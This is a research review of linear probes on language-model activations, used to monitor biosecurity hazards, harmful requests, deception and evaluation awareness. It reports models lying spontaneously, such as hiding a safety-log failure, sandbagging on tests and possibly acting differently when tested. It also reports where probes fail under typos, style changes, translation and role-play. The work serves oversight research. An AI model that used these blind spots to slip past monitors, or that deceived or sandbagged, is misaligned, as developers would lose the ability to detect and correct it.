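Some biological models don't process ordinary language, so probes on them can't be misled by phrasing, though they can still be misled by other similarities. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Evo 2, a model of DNA, to recognise genes for antibiotic resistance. The study matched nearly every such gene with another from the same genome that had a similar length and chemical composition, and tested the probes on genomes they had not seen. A simple probe had an AUROC of 0.888, and one that learned which parts of a sequence to weight most heavily reached 0.977. For genes that help bacteria cause disease, a simple probe reached 0.833 on unfamiliar species.

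Proteins in the same family share an ancestor and tend to have similar structures and functions. Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, measured how much a probe can gain from recognising a family. They trained probes on the activations of two open models, one that designs proteins and one that predicts their structure, using 275 pairs of hazardous and harmless proteins. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.877 when proteins were split randomly between training and test sets, and 0.817 when related proteins were kept in the same set. For a probe on an earlier layer of the design model, the AUROC fell from 0.722 to 0.592, not much better than guessing.

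The best probe used sparse autoencoder features, and the equivalent probe on raw activations fell further, from 0.863 to 0.763. Because there were so few proteins, the results varied by about 0.1 between test groups, so the advantage of features is uncertain. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that probes could detect toxicity in the later layers of the protein language model ProGen2, even when no species appeared in both the training and the test data. This is some further evidence that probes can detect hazards in unfamiliar cases.

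A probe that learns one family of toxins and misses an unrelated one fails on a different hazard, not on a new description of the same hazard. But during training it can learn features shared by that family instead of the hazard itself, just as probes in the text experiments can learn a writing style. Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets hides this problem.

### Which failures involve a change of mode

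Many of the failures with text don't fit any of the three shifts, because they are false alarms in which the referent changed. Replacing "bomb" with "bread" leaves the sentence almost the same but changes what it is about. This is the reverse of Frege's example, in which one planet has two names. A probe that flags both requests doesn't reliably track the hazard, even coarsely, so it is a bad monitor on either view.

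Other failures come from fairly pure changes of wording. Kale and Vishwanath's attacks without formatting make the same demand as the formatted ones, and the pneumonia question is the same question in shorthand. Typos are an even simpler case. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary ones can break probes that have an AUROC of 0.998 on clean text. Deception probes also have trouble with changes of style. The collapse on HarmBench is harder to classify because the new collection differs in both style and kinds of harm.

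Translation comes closest to a change of mode. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a probe on English requests and tested it on machine translations into nine languages. In an easy version, the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. In a hard version, both came from XSTest, whose harmful and harmless requests resemble each other. (The paper at one point calls XSTest's 200 harmful prompts safe, apparently by mistake.) The table shows AUROC for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column shows recall calculated from the hard AUROC under the idealised assumptions used earlier for two overlapping presentations, with a separate threshold for each language.

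| Language | AUROC, easy version | AUROC, hard version | Implied recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 94% |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 87% |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 41% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 11% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 2% |

AUROC fell most in languages with little training text, which also tend to be those whose words the model breaks into many tokens. New vocabulary can't fully explain the drop, because French also replaces nearly all the words and barely lowers AUROC. Poor translation doesn't fully explain it either. Translations into Telugu and Vietnamese were of similar quality by an automatic measure, yet AUROC fell by 0.208 for Telugu and 0.019 for Vietnamese. A second model showed much the same pattern.

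Two explanations remain. The model may recognise a harmful request in Swahili through a state that an English probe doesn't read, as Pierre had one state for Londres and another for London. Or it may understand Swahili too poorly to tell a harmful request from a similar harmless one, so a probe would have nothing to find. A probe trained on Swahili would help decide between these explanations, but Balani and Panda trained only on English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues from tests in 23 languages that models do represent harm in languages like Swahili but fail to act on it. Balani and Panda reply that those tests compared harmful prompts with clearly harmless ones, as did the easy version of their own test, where the results look good even for Amharic.

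The second explanation would make the misses less worrying, since a model that barely understands a request can't give much dangerous help. Only the first explanation would involve a change of mode that matters for a monitor, and no result here establishes it. The same goes for Anthropic's translated and re-encoded prompts, where AUROC stayed fairly high anyway.

None of these experiments included a control that changed as many words but kept the same mode of presentation. They are therefore strong evidence that probes can learn wording instead of the hazard, but they don't clearly show a probe that still detects the hazard when it is reworded and misses it when the mode of presentation changes.

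## Whether a probe trained on one form of deception catches the others

Researchers can easily produce labelled examples of deception by telling a model to lie, and most deception probes are trained on such examples. Developers worry more about other forms of deception, such as a model hiding its actions or abilities without being asked to. A probe therefore has to detect forms of deception that its training set doesn't contain.

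Early results were encouraging. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) introduced the training method described near the beginning, in which a probe learns to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one, and applied the probe to longer scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that gets an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, against company policy, its manager asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 on such scenarios, although it also flagged some completely honest responses.

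Similar probes have since done much worse. One that Natarajan and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, had an AUROC of only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, the model in the original study. It scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies on a set of insider-trading responses from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. On most of the seven datasets in Liars' Bench, such probes are close to chance at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

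### New subjects and new styles

The smallest shift from the training data is a lie about a different subject. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for a small Qwen model that was trained on true and false answers about capital cities and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history at intermediate layers. Each subject had only 12 facts, and all the lies came from the same template, so the probe may have learned to detect the template rather than lying.

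Natarajan and colleagues have broader evidence that the subject of the training material hardly matters. They trained probes on twelve datasets, including numerical comparisons, chains of cause and effect, and one set that contained no facts. The choice of dataset explained only 2.5% of the variation in the probes' AUROC.

Changes in style affect probes more. Sachin Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested Google's Gemma 3 models at four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered factual questions under an instruction to be honest or to give a false answer, and probes on these responses had AUROCs of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as slang, sarcasm or pirate speech. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, for the largest. Kumar attributes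 this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully and so overwriting the stylistic cues that the probe had learned.

With four of the styles added to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four rose to 0.979 and 0.983 for these two models. Most of the largest model's improvement from chance came with a change of layer. Kumar had switched from layer 27 to layer 34 for this experiment, and at layer 34 a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen ones. About 0.44 of the improvement therefore came with the new layer, and about 0.06 came from the extra styles. Sarcasm remained the hardest style, at 0.932, which corresponds to a recall of about 41% at 1% false alarms under the idealised assumptions used earlier.

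These are all changes of wording. A sarcastic lie is still a lie, so a monitor that misses it is a bad monitor on any of the three views. A defender of the referent view can add that using a different layer and adding a few more examples fixed most of the failures.

### Sixteen kinds of deception

Detecting one kind of deception with a probe trained on another is harder. To find out what makes a probe work, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, tokens and layers, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The choice of instruction pair, one honest and one deceptive, explained 70.6% of the variation, and 71.0% when they repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

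The researchers conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than any particular content. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The study used dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers. Most of its methods for choosing tokens also left out the end of the sentence, where a factual statement turns out to be true or false, so the facts had little chance to affect the results.

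Natarajan and colleagues then tested three ways of choosing a probe for Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of responses. The general probe, with instructions to pretend to be honest or deceptive, had an average AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on a small validation sample averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each test set, from those aimed at particular kinds of deception, raised the average to 0.797. The gain differed greatly between sets:

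| What the model does in the test set | General probe | Best probe for a particular kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to convince a user in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeats a lie about a fact it knows | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately underperforms on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies under pressure about a fact it knows | 0.374 | 0.697 |

A developer couldn't count on an average of 0.797, because Natarajan and colleagues got it by running all the probes on each test set and keeping the best result, which requires knowing which responses are deceptive. Keeping the best result also inflates the average, because some probes score well by chance. The smallest test set has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, and on samples of that size a probe with a true AUROC of 0.70 would usually score between 0.56 and 0.84. If 16 such probes made independent errors, the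 best score would be about 0.83 on average, even though all 16 were equally good. Real probes make similar errors on the same responses, so the inflation is smaller than this but not zero.

Luck doesn't explain all of the gain, though. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe that did best on one half of a test set also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new test sets for the sixteen kinds of deception, so they could match probes to kinds in advance. The matched probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only 8. A developer who knows which kind of deception to expect can therefore get some of the gain by using the matched probe, though it is often not the best one for that kind.

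The activations contain information that nearly always separates honest from deceptive responses, but the probes trained on instructions often fail to detect it, despite its presence in the sets where they scored low. Probes trained on 80% of a test set and tested on the rest had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. However, the signal might differ from set to set, and it need not be deception. Probes for harmful requests were also nearly perfect on familiar collections, partly because those collections differed in style.

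These misses occur because the kind of deception changes, so they don't favour either side in the dispute about modes of presentation. They do support the practical form of the third view, that a probe should be fitted to a particular threat.

### Scores far below one half

The score of 0.374 in the table is worse than guessing, and Kumar found much lower scores. Kumar trained probes on three sets of responses from Gemma 3: false answers the model was told to give, deception by characters in role-play, and answers that contradict what the model seems to believe. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on its own set. The table shows each probe's AUROC on the other sets.

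| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed false answers → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → instructed false answers | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → instructed false answers | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
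| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

The 24 scores average 0.52. To check whether the probes had read the wrong layer, Kumar retrained those for the two largest models at the layer that worked best for the test set, but the average didn't improve. The sets differ in format and wording as well as in the kind of deception, and role-play may also change how the model represents what it is saying. The table therefore can't show which difference caused the low scores.

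An AUROC of 0.147 means that the honest response scores higher in 85% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive response. Reversing the sign of the probe would give 0.853, so its direction carries information about the new set. But only someone with labelled examples from that set would know to reverse it. Without them, the probe is worse than random guessing as a monitor, because it is more likely to flag honest responses than deceptive ones.

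A probe that ranks lies above honest answers in its training set can reverse that ranking in another set, even if it responds partly to deception itself. For example, a probe might add 1 to its score for deception and 2 for a confident tone. If only the lies sound confident in the training set, lies score 3 and honest answers score 0. If only the honest answers sound confident in the next set, lies score 1 and honest answers score 2.

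A probe can also get a very high or very low AUROC without responding to deception. Al Zami and colleagues report results on a part of Liars' Bench in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. A probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.12 at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, while one trained in the same way at layer 40 had 0.936. In this dataset, 125 of the 139 lies are statements of ignorance, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers, so checking only whether a response denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the responses along 1,000 random directions at layer 40, and 2.5% of these directions reached an AUROC of 0.926 or more.

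When two sets of responses differ this plainly, many directions will separate them, and chance partly determines whether the lies score high or low. Kumar's set of contradicted beliefs may be another such case, since probes trained on it scored 1.00 at every model size. That would explain why the score in the second row of the table rises from 0.215 to 0.753 and then falls to 0.147 as the models get larger. Kumar reports no comparison with random directions, so this is a guess.

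The layer 40 probe would not have helped in practice either, despite its AUROC of 0.936. At the threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies.

### One direction or several

A single direction is enough to detect deception within one set of examples. Kumar's ordinary linear probe, which measures activations along one direction, w, had AUROCs of at least 0.998. Kumar nevertheless concludes that deception isn't represented along a single direction, because on the same data a probe restricted to one dimension had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while one with five dimensions reached 0.91 to 0.99. But the single dimension in that test was the direction in which the activations vary most, and there is no particular reason to expect that direction to represent deception.

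The transfer table is better evidence against a single direction for all deception, but it shows only that the directions found in training did not transfer, and a better direction might exist. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using results from Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on true and false statements of five types, such as definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction. These probes worked well on one another's types but scored about 0.55 on two other sets, one of which involved flattering the user. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every set, so a shared direction existed that the narrower training had missed.

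Ying and colleagues also found both general and specialised directions. They extracted five orthogonal directions, each of which separated true from false in all their datasets. After they removed these and some partly shared directions from the activations, they still found directions that worked on one dataset but were close to chance on the others. A probe trained on a single dataset can use a mix of general and specialised directions, because both help on that dataset, and its training examples don't show which will work on others.

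To explain why some pairs of sets transfer well and others don't, Ying and colleagues compared the directions of the probes. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.56). A version weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, explained 98%:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb)).

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores that probes a and b give to the same test responses. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries, with variances of 9 and 1, and the probes are a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). The probes are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their weighted cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, because both probes' scores depend mostly on the first entry, which varies far more than the second.

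The close fit is less surprising if probe b learned from the test set and separates it almost perfectly, because any probe whose scores rise and fall with b's will then separate it too. But to calculate the measure, researchers need labelled examples of the new form of deception to train b. They can therefore use it to explain a failure afterwards, but not to warn developers about a form of deception for which nobody has collected examples yet.

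Natarajan and colleagues calculated correlations of this kind between their probes. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, so these six probes are nearly interchangeable. The probe for counterfeit evidence correlated less with the others. Instructing a model to produce a white lie or a forgery seems to yield much the same direction, although people see the two as plainly different kinds of deception.

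### Lies that nobody asked for

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested the shift that matters most in deployment, from instructed to spontaneous deception. In the instructed cases, the system prompt tells Llama-3.1-70B to deceive by fabrication (making something up) or omission (leaving out something relevant). In the spontaneous cases, the model has an incentive to deceive but no instruction to. For example, it compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard has injured a worker, and reporting the failure would bring heavy fines. A user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. Another language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, judged which spontaneous answers were deceptive.

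Luikham calculated a direction from honest to deceptive responses in each setting. The cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions. Probes also carried over, but not equally well both ways:

| Trained on → tested on | AUROC | Deceptive responses caught | Honest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
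| Spontaneous → instructed | 0.999 | 100% | 4% |
| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 0.981 | 91% | 4% |
| Instructed → spontaneous | 0.918 | 82% | 3% |

The earlier calculation gave an AUROC of 0.92 for a cosine of 0.5, which is very close to the last row. The match is probably a coincidence, because the cosine is the same in both directions and the calculation would therefore give 0.92 for the first row too, where the AUROC is 0.999.

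Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns to detect them also works in other settings. But the instructed test may be easier. A probe trained on instructed deception scores 1.000 in its own setting, where the prompts explicitly tell the model to answer deceptively, and almost any sensible probe might do well there. The 0.918 also comes from the best of several arrangements, in which the probe was trained on the last token of the prompt and tested on the response. At layers 20 and 25, the same arrangement did no better than chance.

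The classifiers that also had to name the type of deception showed a much larger gap. The one trained on instructed responses recognised 99.5% of honest responses in the spontaneous setting, but correctly labelled only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. The one trained on spontaneous responses and tested on instructed ones recognised 94% of honest responses and correctly labelled 100% of fabrications and 92% of omissions. A developer who fears invented safety records more than incomplete ones therefore couldn't rely on a classifier trained on instructed examples to tell them apart.

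Still, the two settings share something that affects what the model does. Luikham pushed the model's activations against the instructed-fabrication direction while it answered in the spontaneous setting. About 97% of the answers that had been fabrications became honest, compared with 35% for random directions. The number of fabrications was small, but the difference is large.

Of these transfer experiments, this one comes closest to a change in mode of presentation. The model fabricates or omits in both settings, but it may represent its answer as what the instruction requires in one and as a way to avoid a fine in the other. Someone who thinks modes of presentation matter can point to the fall in recall from 91% to 82%. A defender of the referent view can reply that the probe still detected most of the deception, and that the wording changed too. The instructed prompts begin with definitions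 of several types of deception, which the spontaneous prompts don't have, and Luikham did not control for this.

### The same statement with a different purpose

Ying and colleagues' probes failed on two sets. In one of them, the model receives ordinary true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, and true ones break the instruction, so Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies. This label is odd because a model that tells the truth when instructed to lie is disobeying, not lying.

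The probes do little better than guessing whichever statements count as lies, so a defender of the referent view can't explain the failure by disputing the labels. If false statements count as the lies, an AUROC of about 0.55 becomes about 0.45. The same probes had separated true from false statements almost perfectly before the model was supposed to be pretending. This is some of the best evidence that modes matter, because the probes are still tested on simple true and false statements, and what changes is how the model treats them. Researchers would also have to try an equally long instruction unrelated to honesty to rule out an effect of the added words.

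Natarajan and colleagues describe one case that fits this pattern. They told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about a software problem before two crashes. The general probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for outright lies correctly did not. The researchers suggest that the general probe may classify honesty as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

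The evidence that Kumar's probes detect the instruction to deceive comes from failed lies, which are responses that were supposed to be false but contained the correct answer. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the responses that were supposed to be false failed in this way. The probe for the 4-billion-parameter model still had an AUROC of 0.999 on the failed lies and 0.998 on the successful ones. For the largest model, the figures were 0.998 and 1.000. The method of separating failed lies from successful ones was crude. For example, it counted "World War II" as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". But better sorting would hardly change the result, since almost every response under the deceptive instruction scored above almost every honest one.

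Perhaps the model intended to deceive each time and sometimes failed, or perhaps the probe merely recognised the instruction. *Representations in Motion* (2026) shows that the activations contain more information than such a probe uses. In that experiment too, failed lies stayed close to successful ones along the direction from honesty to lying. But a classifier that followed three directions across the layers distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. A probe that treats failed lies like successful ones tracks a condition that usually produces false statements. It doesn't track the false statements themselves, even in the coarsest sense, so if they were the target, a defender of the referent view has as much reason as anyone to object.

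The opposite test holds the response fixed and changes only whether it is a lie. Al Zami and colleagues ran this test on the denials of knowledge from Liars' Bench, using only the Llama-3.3-70B responses that were exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies, because the model had shown that it knew the answer, and 112 were honest. The probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.779. The range for random directions extended to 0.733, so only a small part of the probe's score is clearly due to its training.

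They also built a direction for knowledge, without using any of the model's own lies. It separates questions the model can answer from questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on a Mistral model, but it didn't beat random directions on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. Directions based on role-played honest and deceptive characters mostly tracked how a denial was worded.

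An AUROC of 0.793 implies a recall of only about 12% at a 1% false alarm rate, under the same idealised assumptions as before. The lies and the honest denials also answer different questions, so even this signal may partly reflect the topic of the questions. The experiment supports the third view more than the other two. The responses have identical wording, so nobody could label them by reading them, and the only relevant difference is whether the model knows the answer.

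### Whether the examples are deception

The other set on which Ying and colleagues' probes failed contains answers that the model changed to please the user. The model answers a science question, then gets the same question from a user who claims expertise and prefers a different answer. If the model switches, Ying and colleagues count the new answer as a lie. On these cases, probes trained on four of the types of truth had an AUROC of 0.62 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.74 for the version of the model before it was trained as a chat assistant. They infer that this training moves flattery away from other falsehoods in the model's activations. But a user who claims a doctorate in mathematics may also change the model's mind, in which case the new answer is sincere and a lie detector should not flag it.

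Role-play raises a similar doubt about the scenarios that made deception probes look promising. Smith and colleagues point out that the insider-trading test gives the model a name, a job and an elaborate persona, so the model may treat the lie to its manager as part of a story. They also tried a scenario from MASK, the honesty benchmark, in which the model plays a secret service agent and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it narrated the agent's posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. When they asked it who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it very often named AI researchers or engineers.

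Deceptive behaviour can come from very different processes. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from animal research. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. Only the last is the strategic deception that most worries safety researchers. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. By default, Smith and colleagues expect the simpler forms to have separate mechanisms inside a model. If they do, it would be unsurprising for a probe trained on one simple form to miss another, and even catching both wouldn't show that the probe can detect strategic deception.

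The evidence also comes from few models, mostly from the Llama and Gemma families, and some labels are uncertain. Luikham rated 120 responses by hand, and the judge model's labels matched those ratings in 85% of cases for fabrication and 82% for omission. Kumar planned a fourth set of examples, showing deliberate underperformance, but no model produced more than one usable example in up to 2,000 questions.

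## Whether evaluation-awareness probes detect the model's view of its own situation

A model can deliberately underperform on a test only if it recognises that it is taking one, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and those tests mislead them if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was in a test. Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested doesn't work well, because the question itself suggests a test. Probes avoid that problem, at least in principle.

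Some evidence suggests that mentioning a test changes what models do. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, and with 13.2% when told in the prompt that a grader would assess the response. But compliance also fell, to 12.2%, when they were told that the situation was real. The models may simply become more careful when told that something is at stake.

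### Knowing of a test and knowing that one is in it

Developers want an evaluation-awareness probe to respond when the model represents that it is now being tested, whatever the prompt looks like. But the probe might instead respond to any text about tests, or to prompts that look like tests, such as a question with four lettered options, which a student could paste into a chat.

Philosophers call this last kind of belief self-locating. In 1979 John Perry described a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the customer with the torn sack. The shopper believes all along that the customer with the torn sack is making a mess, but stops to fix the sack only on realising "I am making a mess". Both beliefs concern the same person and the same mess. In the same year, David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, including that one lives on the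 tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two it is.

Lewis concluded that the content of such a belief is a property the believer ascribes to itself, not a proposition about the world. Perry kept ordinary propositions as the content and attributed the difference to the state through which the believer holds them. A probe reads states, so it could in principle detect the difference on either account.

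A model that knows researchers use HarmBench to test models, but doesn't realise that it is being tested now, is in the shopper's position. Developers who run a test already know that it is a test, so they need a monitor to detect whether the model thinks it is being tested. Most of the experiments nevertheless label prompts by their source.

### One situation under several descriptions

A model that correctly believes it is being tested might take the test to be a benchmark question, a conversation with an examiner, a simulation with invented people, or a safety audit. These views plausibly lead to different behaviour. A model that sees a benchmark question has reason to answer correctly, while one that suspects an audit may have reason to look harmless. A model can also treat a scenario as fiction and play along without thinking about tests.

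Researchers build probes from examples that mix several of these. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of short openings from earlier work. In each pair, one opening describes ordinary use and the other describes a test. The test openings include "The following is a benchmark test query", "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "The following is a fake scenario". Five of the 16 test openings describe the text that follows, and the other 11 describe the model or its conversation. The probe's direction is the average difference over all 16 pairs.

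Donnelly and colleagues reproduce the only pair given in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports the company's safety testing of that model. The pair is written in the third person: "the Assistant" is either talking with a user or being tested through a simulated conversation. If the model identifies with the Assistant, the testing description gives it the same information as "You are being tested". If it treats the Assistant as a character whose lines it is writing, it may be more like the shopper before the discovery.

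### The best of 480 probes

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B. Its most useful probe came from pairs of examples built on questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", with Yes and No as lettered options. The assistant chooses the letter for Yes in one example of each pair and the letter for No in the other. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations at the Yes letters and at the No letters.

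The study used six datasets of contrasting examples to build 480 probes, one per dataset at each of the model's 80 layers. It chose a layer for each dataset by AUROC on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half of them test questions and half real users' requests, and then reported the six chosen probes' AUROC on the same 400 prompts. The scores ranged from 0.642 to 0.829, with the highest from a probe built from SAD itself. The yes-or-no probe scored 0.816.

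Choosing and scoring probes on the same prompts inflates the results, but Nguyen and colleagues also compared the yes-or-no probe with simple alternatives. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.584, the number of special characters gave 0.598, and a random direction at the same layer gave 0.517. They concluded that the probe had learned something meaningful about evaluation.

These comparisons were too easy. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on only the word counts of the same 400 prompts, and it got an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts held out from training. Words like "choices" identified the test questions, and words like "write" and "message" identified the real requests. Comparing this classifier with the yes-or-no probe isn't fair, because only the classifier learned from labelled SAD prompts. But its score shows that the two halves differ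 so much that almost any direction related to a prompt's format or source would separate them.

Noël also ran a stricter version of the random control on four smaller Qwen models, using the same kind of yes-or-no pairs. It follows the real procedure, including choosing the best layer, but randomly reverses the difference within each pair so that the resulting direction can't carry information about testing. It also counts an AUROC of 0.3 as equal to one of 0.7. These meaningless directions scored 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as the published probes had. For the seven-billion-parameter model, they averaged about 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt format, while the published figure was 0.690. A random direction read at one fixed layer, like the one that scored 0.517, doesn't show how high a meaningless direction can score under the full procedure. Noël's control covered only the small models,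 so it doesn't show how the 70B probe would have fared.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied their probe to tests for deception. It classified 100% of an insider-trading set as test-like, 94.2% of a set on deliberate underperformance and 80.6% of a role-playing set, but only 37.0% of a set of short questions for catching liars. They suggest that current deception tests look artificial to models. That may well be true, but the percentages could equally reflect surface features of the prompts, since the probe also flagged real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark items.

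They also told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Pushing its activations along the probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The model was underperforming because it was told to, so its behavior may not have depended on any view about whether it was in a test.

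### Whether larger models are more aware

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the yes-or-no pairs and the SAD prompts to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured awareness by how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5. They reported that it follows a power law in model size and suggested using the law to forecast awareness in future models. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis because those models' scores didn't rise with size and because other researchers suspected that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions.

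The trend looks much less regular within model families. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same method on 11 models. In Gemma 2, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion, then partly recovered. A Llama model with one billion parameters had the highest score, 0.873, but did no better than chance when Manek asked it directly to classify the prompts.

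Noël suggests that the results disagree because the trend depends on how the researcher words the contrast. Noël wrote six ways of telling a model that it is in a test and six ways of telling it that it is in real use, then paired them to make 36 contrasts around identical tasks. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 contrasts and negative for 15. Changing only the real-use wording could move the correlation from −0.82 to +0.94.

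Correlations over four models are usually weak evidence, but when Noël split the SAD prompts in half, each contrast gave much the same trend on both halves. Two other model families also produced trends in both directions. Less than 1% of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between the models. Noël calculates that adding more test prompts would hardly help, but that averaging over about nine wordings might allow a fair comparison if models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

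The original correlation with size across the 15 models fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after Noël subtracted the part of each score that comes from picking the best of many layers. The stricter control with reversed pairs would require running all those models again. Two of the released score files also store layers and prompts in the opposite order from the others. It is still unclear which order the researchers intended, and the sign of the published trend depends on it. Nayan and colleagues, who asked 37 models to classify transcripts, found that AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in size, and that training to follow instructions often mattered more. A weak upward trend is plausible, but it is unlikely to follow a law that could be used for forecasting.

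### Where the probe reads

Heidari and colleagues avoided one weakness of the earlier work. They built their probe from the 16 pairs of closely similar openings and never used it to choose among datasets. They then tested it on 100 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK and 100 from WildChat. In all six models (7 to 49 billion parameters), the best layer reached an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

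The exception is Nemotron, the largest of the six. At the prompt's last token, its AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance after that, whereas the other models separated the prompts best at later layers. When Heidari and colleagues instead averaged the probe's score over all the tokens, Nemotron's middle layers did separate the two sets, but with an AUROC of about 0.3, meaning that the probe tended to score MASK prompts as more like real use than WildChat prompts. A threshold set on two other benchmarks, a set of school maths problems and TruthfulQA, therefore classified MASK prompts the wrong way round. A monitor based on this reading would have flagged mostly ordinary conversations.

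Heidari and colleagues had checkpoints from every stage of training for the Olmo models, and the probe already separated the two sets of prompts in the base version. A base model has learned to continue text but not yet to answer as an assistant. It seems unlikely to have a view about whether anyone is testing it, so at that stage the probe probably responds to a property of the text. Later training improved the separation and changed the probe's direction somewhat (the cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 in the smaller Olmo and 0.83 in the larger). The probe may have come to track more than that property, but we can't tell from the AUROC.

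They also had GPT-5.4 grade the models' answers and reasoning on 1,000 MASK prompts for signs of awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's generations showed none. For individual prompts, the grades barely correlated with the probe's scores. The correlations were below 0.19 in absolute value and not clearly stronger than those for random directions.

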